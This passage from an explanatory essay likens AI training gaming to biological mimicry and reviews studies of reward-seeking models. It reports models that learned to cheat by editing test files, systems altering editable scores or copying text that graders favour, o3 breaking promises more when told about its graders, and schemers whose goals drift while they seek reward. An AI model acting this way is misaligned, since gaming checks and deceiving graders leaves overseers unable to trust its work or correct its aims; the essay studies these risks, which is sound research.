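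Højmark and colleagues used the same method on two systems that the safety organisation Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks. Both had learned to cheat by editing the test files. The cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI system, followed the grader's preference by an average margin of 86 percentage points, against 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, the margin rose only from 2 to 15. Since the documents did not mention this cheat, learning it seems to have come with a broader tendency to do what graders reward. They also cite a 2025 experiment by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which rewarding unintended behaviour led to wider misbehaviour.

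The two systems fit Darwin's suggestion that a mimic begins with some likeness to its model, since the one that already leaned toward the grader moved much further in that direction. But two systems are weak evidence, and the comparison is not quite fair to Kimi K2.5 because the documents described OpenAI's graders and leadership. Comparing each system only before and after it learned to cheat also leaves out what happened in between.

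It is unclear whether the o3 result generalises. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an openly documented system with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 may not have become a reward-seeker, or the documents may not have changed its beliefs in a way that affected its behaviour. Højmark and colleagues had warned that this ambiguity would make a negative result on a new system hard to interpret. The increase has so far appeared in only one training run, and training gaming may not be a usual result of reinforcement learning.

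### Whether later training refines it

The gap between o3's responses to the two sets of documents could have grown because the system used the same strategy more often or because it used a better one, and only the second would be refinement. The measurements cannot fully distinguish these explanations, because a cruder strategy used in 78 percent of cases would produce the same gap as a subtler one.

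However, the experiment resembles the crosses in which Clarke and Sheppard put the same genes into different races of swallowtail. Højmark and colleagues gave an early and a late version of o3 the same information about the grader, and it affected the late version's promise-breaking about five times as much. Knowing exactly what a grader rewards is therefore of little use to a system that seldom acts on the knowledge, just as a gene that shortens only a mimic's tails does nothing in a non-mimic. The two-step hypothesis would predict this order, in which a disposition to satisfy graders comes first and accurate knowledge of them becomes valuable later. But the disposition could have grown gradually, and nobody has shown that o3's knowledge of its graders improved after o3 began to act on that knowledge.

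Such knowledge could plausibly improve through training. Højmark and colleagues note that systems sometimes misjudge whether a grader is present or what it rewards, and that further training usually reduces these mistakes. They worry that training against bad behaviour could have the same effect, by teaching a system what graders penalize without changing its aims. In earlier work by several of the same researchers, this kind of training carried over less well to new situations when the system was more aware of its graders, though they regard that evidence as preliminary.

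*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* examined what happens to shortcuts after AI systems have learned them. In four controlled settings, systems learned to exploit their scoring, for example by copying text that automatic measures favoured or by altering a score they could edit. In some cases, their ordinary performance stayed the same or improved while the shortcut became more common. Some shortcuts spread during further training, and some became harder to remove. But a strategy can become more widespread or persistent without becoming more refined, just as a mimetic form can become common without becoming a better copy.

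Training may also refine a schemer's behaviour without refining its goal. Once a system seeks reward as a means to something else, many different goals would produce the same behaviour, so grading that behaviour can't favour one goal over another. Carlsmith therefore thinks that the goal might "float around" as training continues. Similarly, selection for mimicry can neither improve nor preserve a part of a mimic's wing that birds never see.
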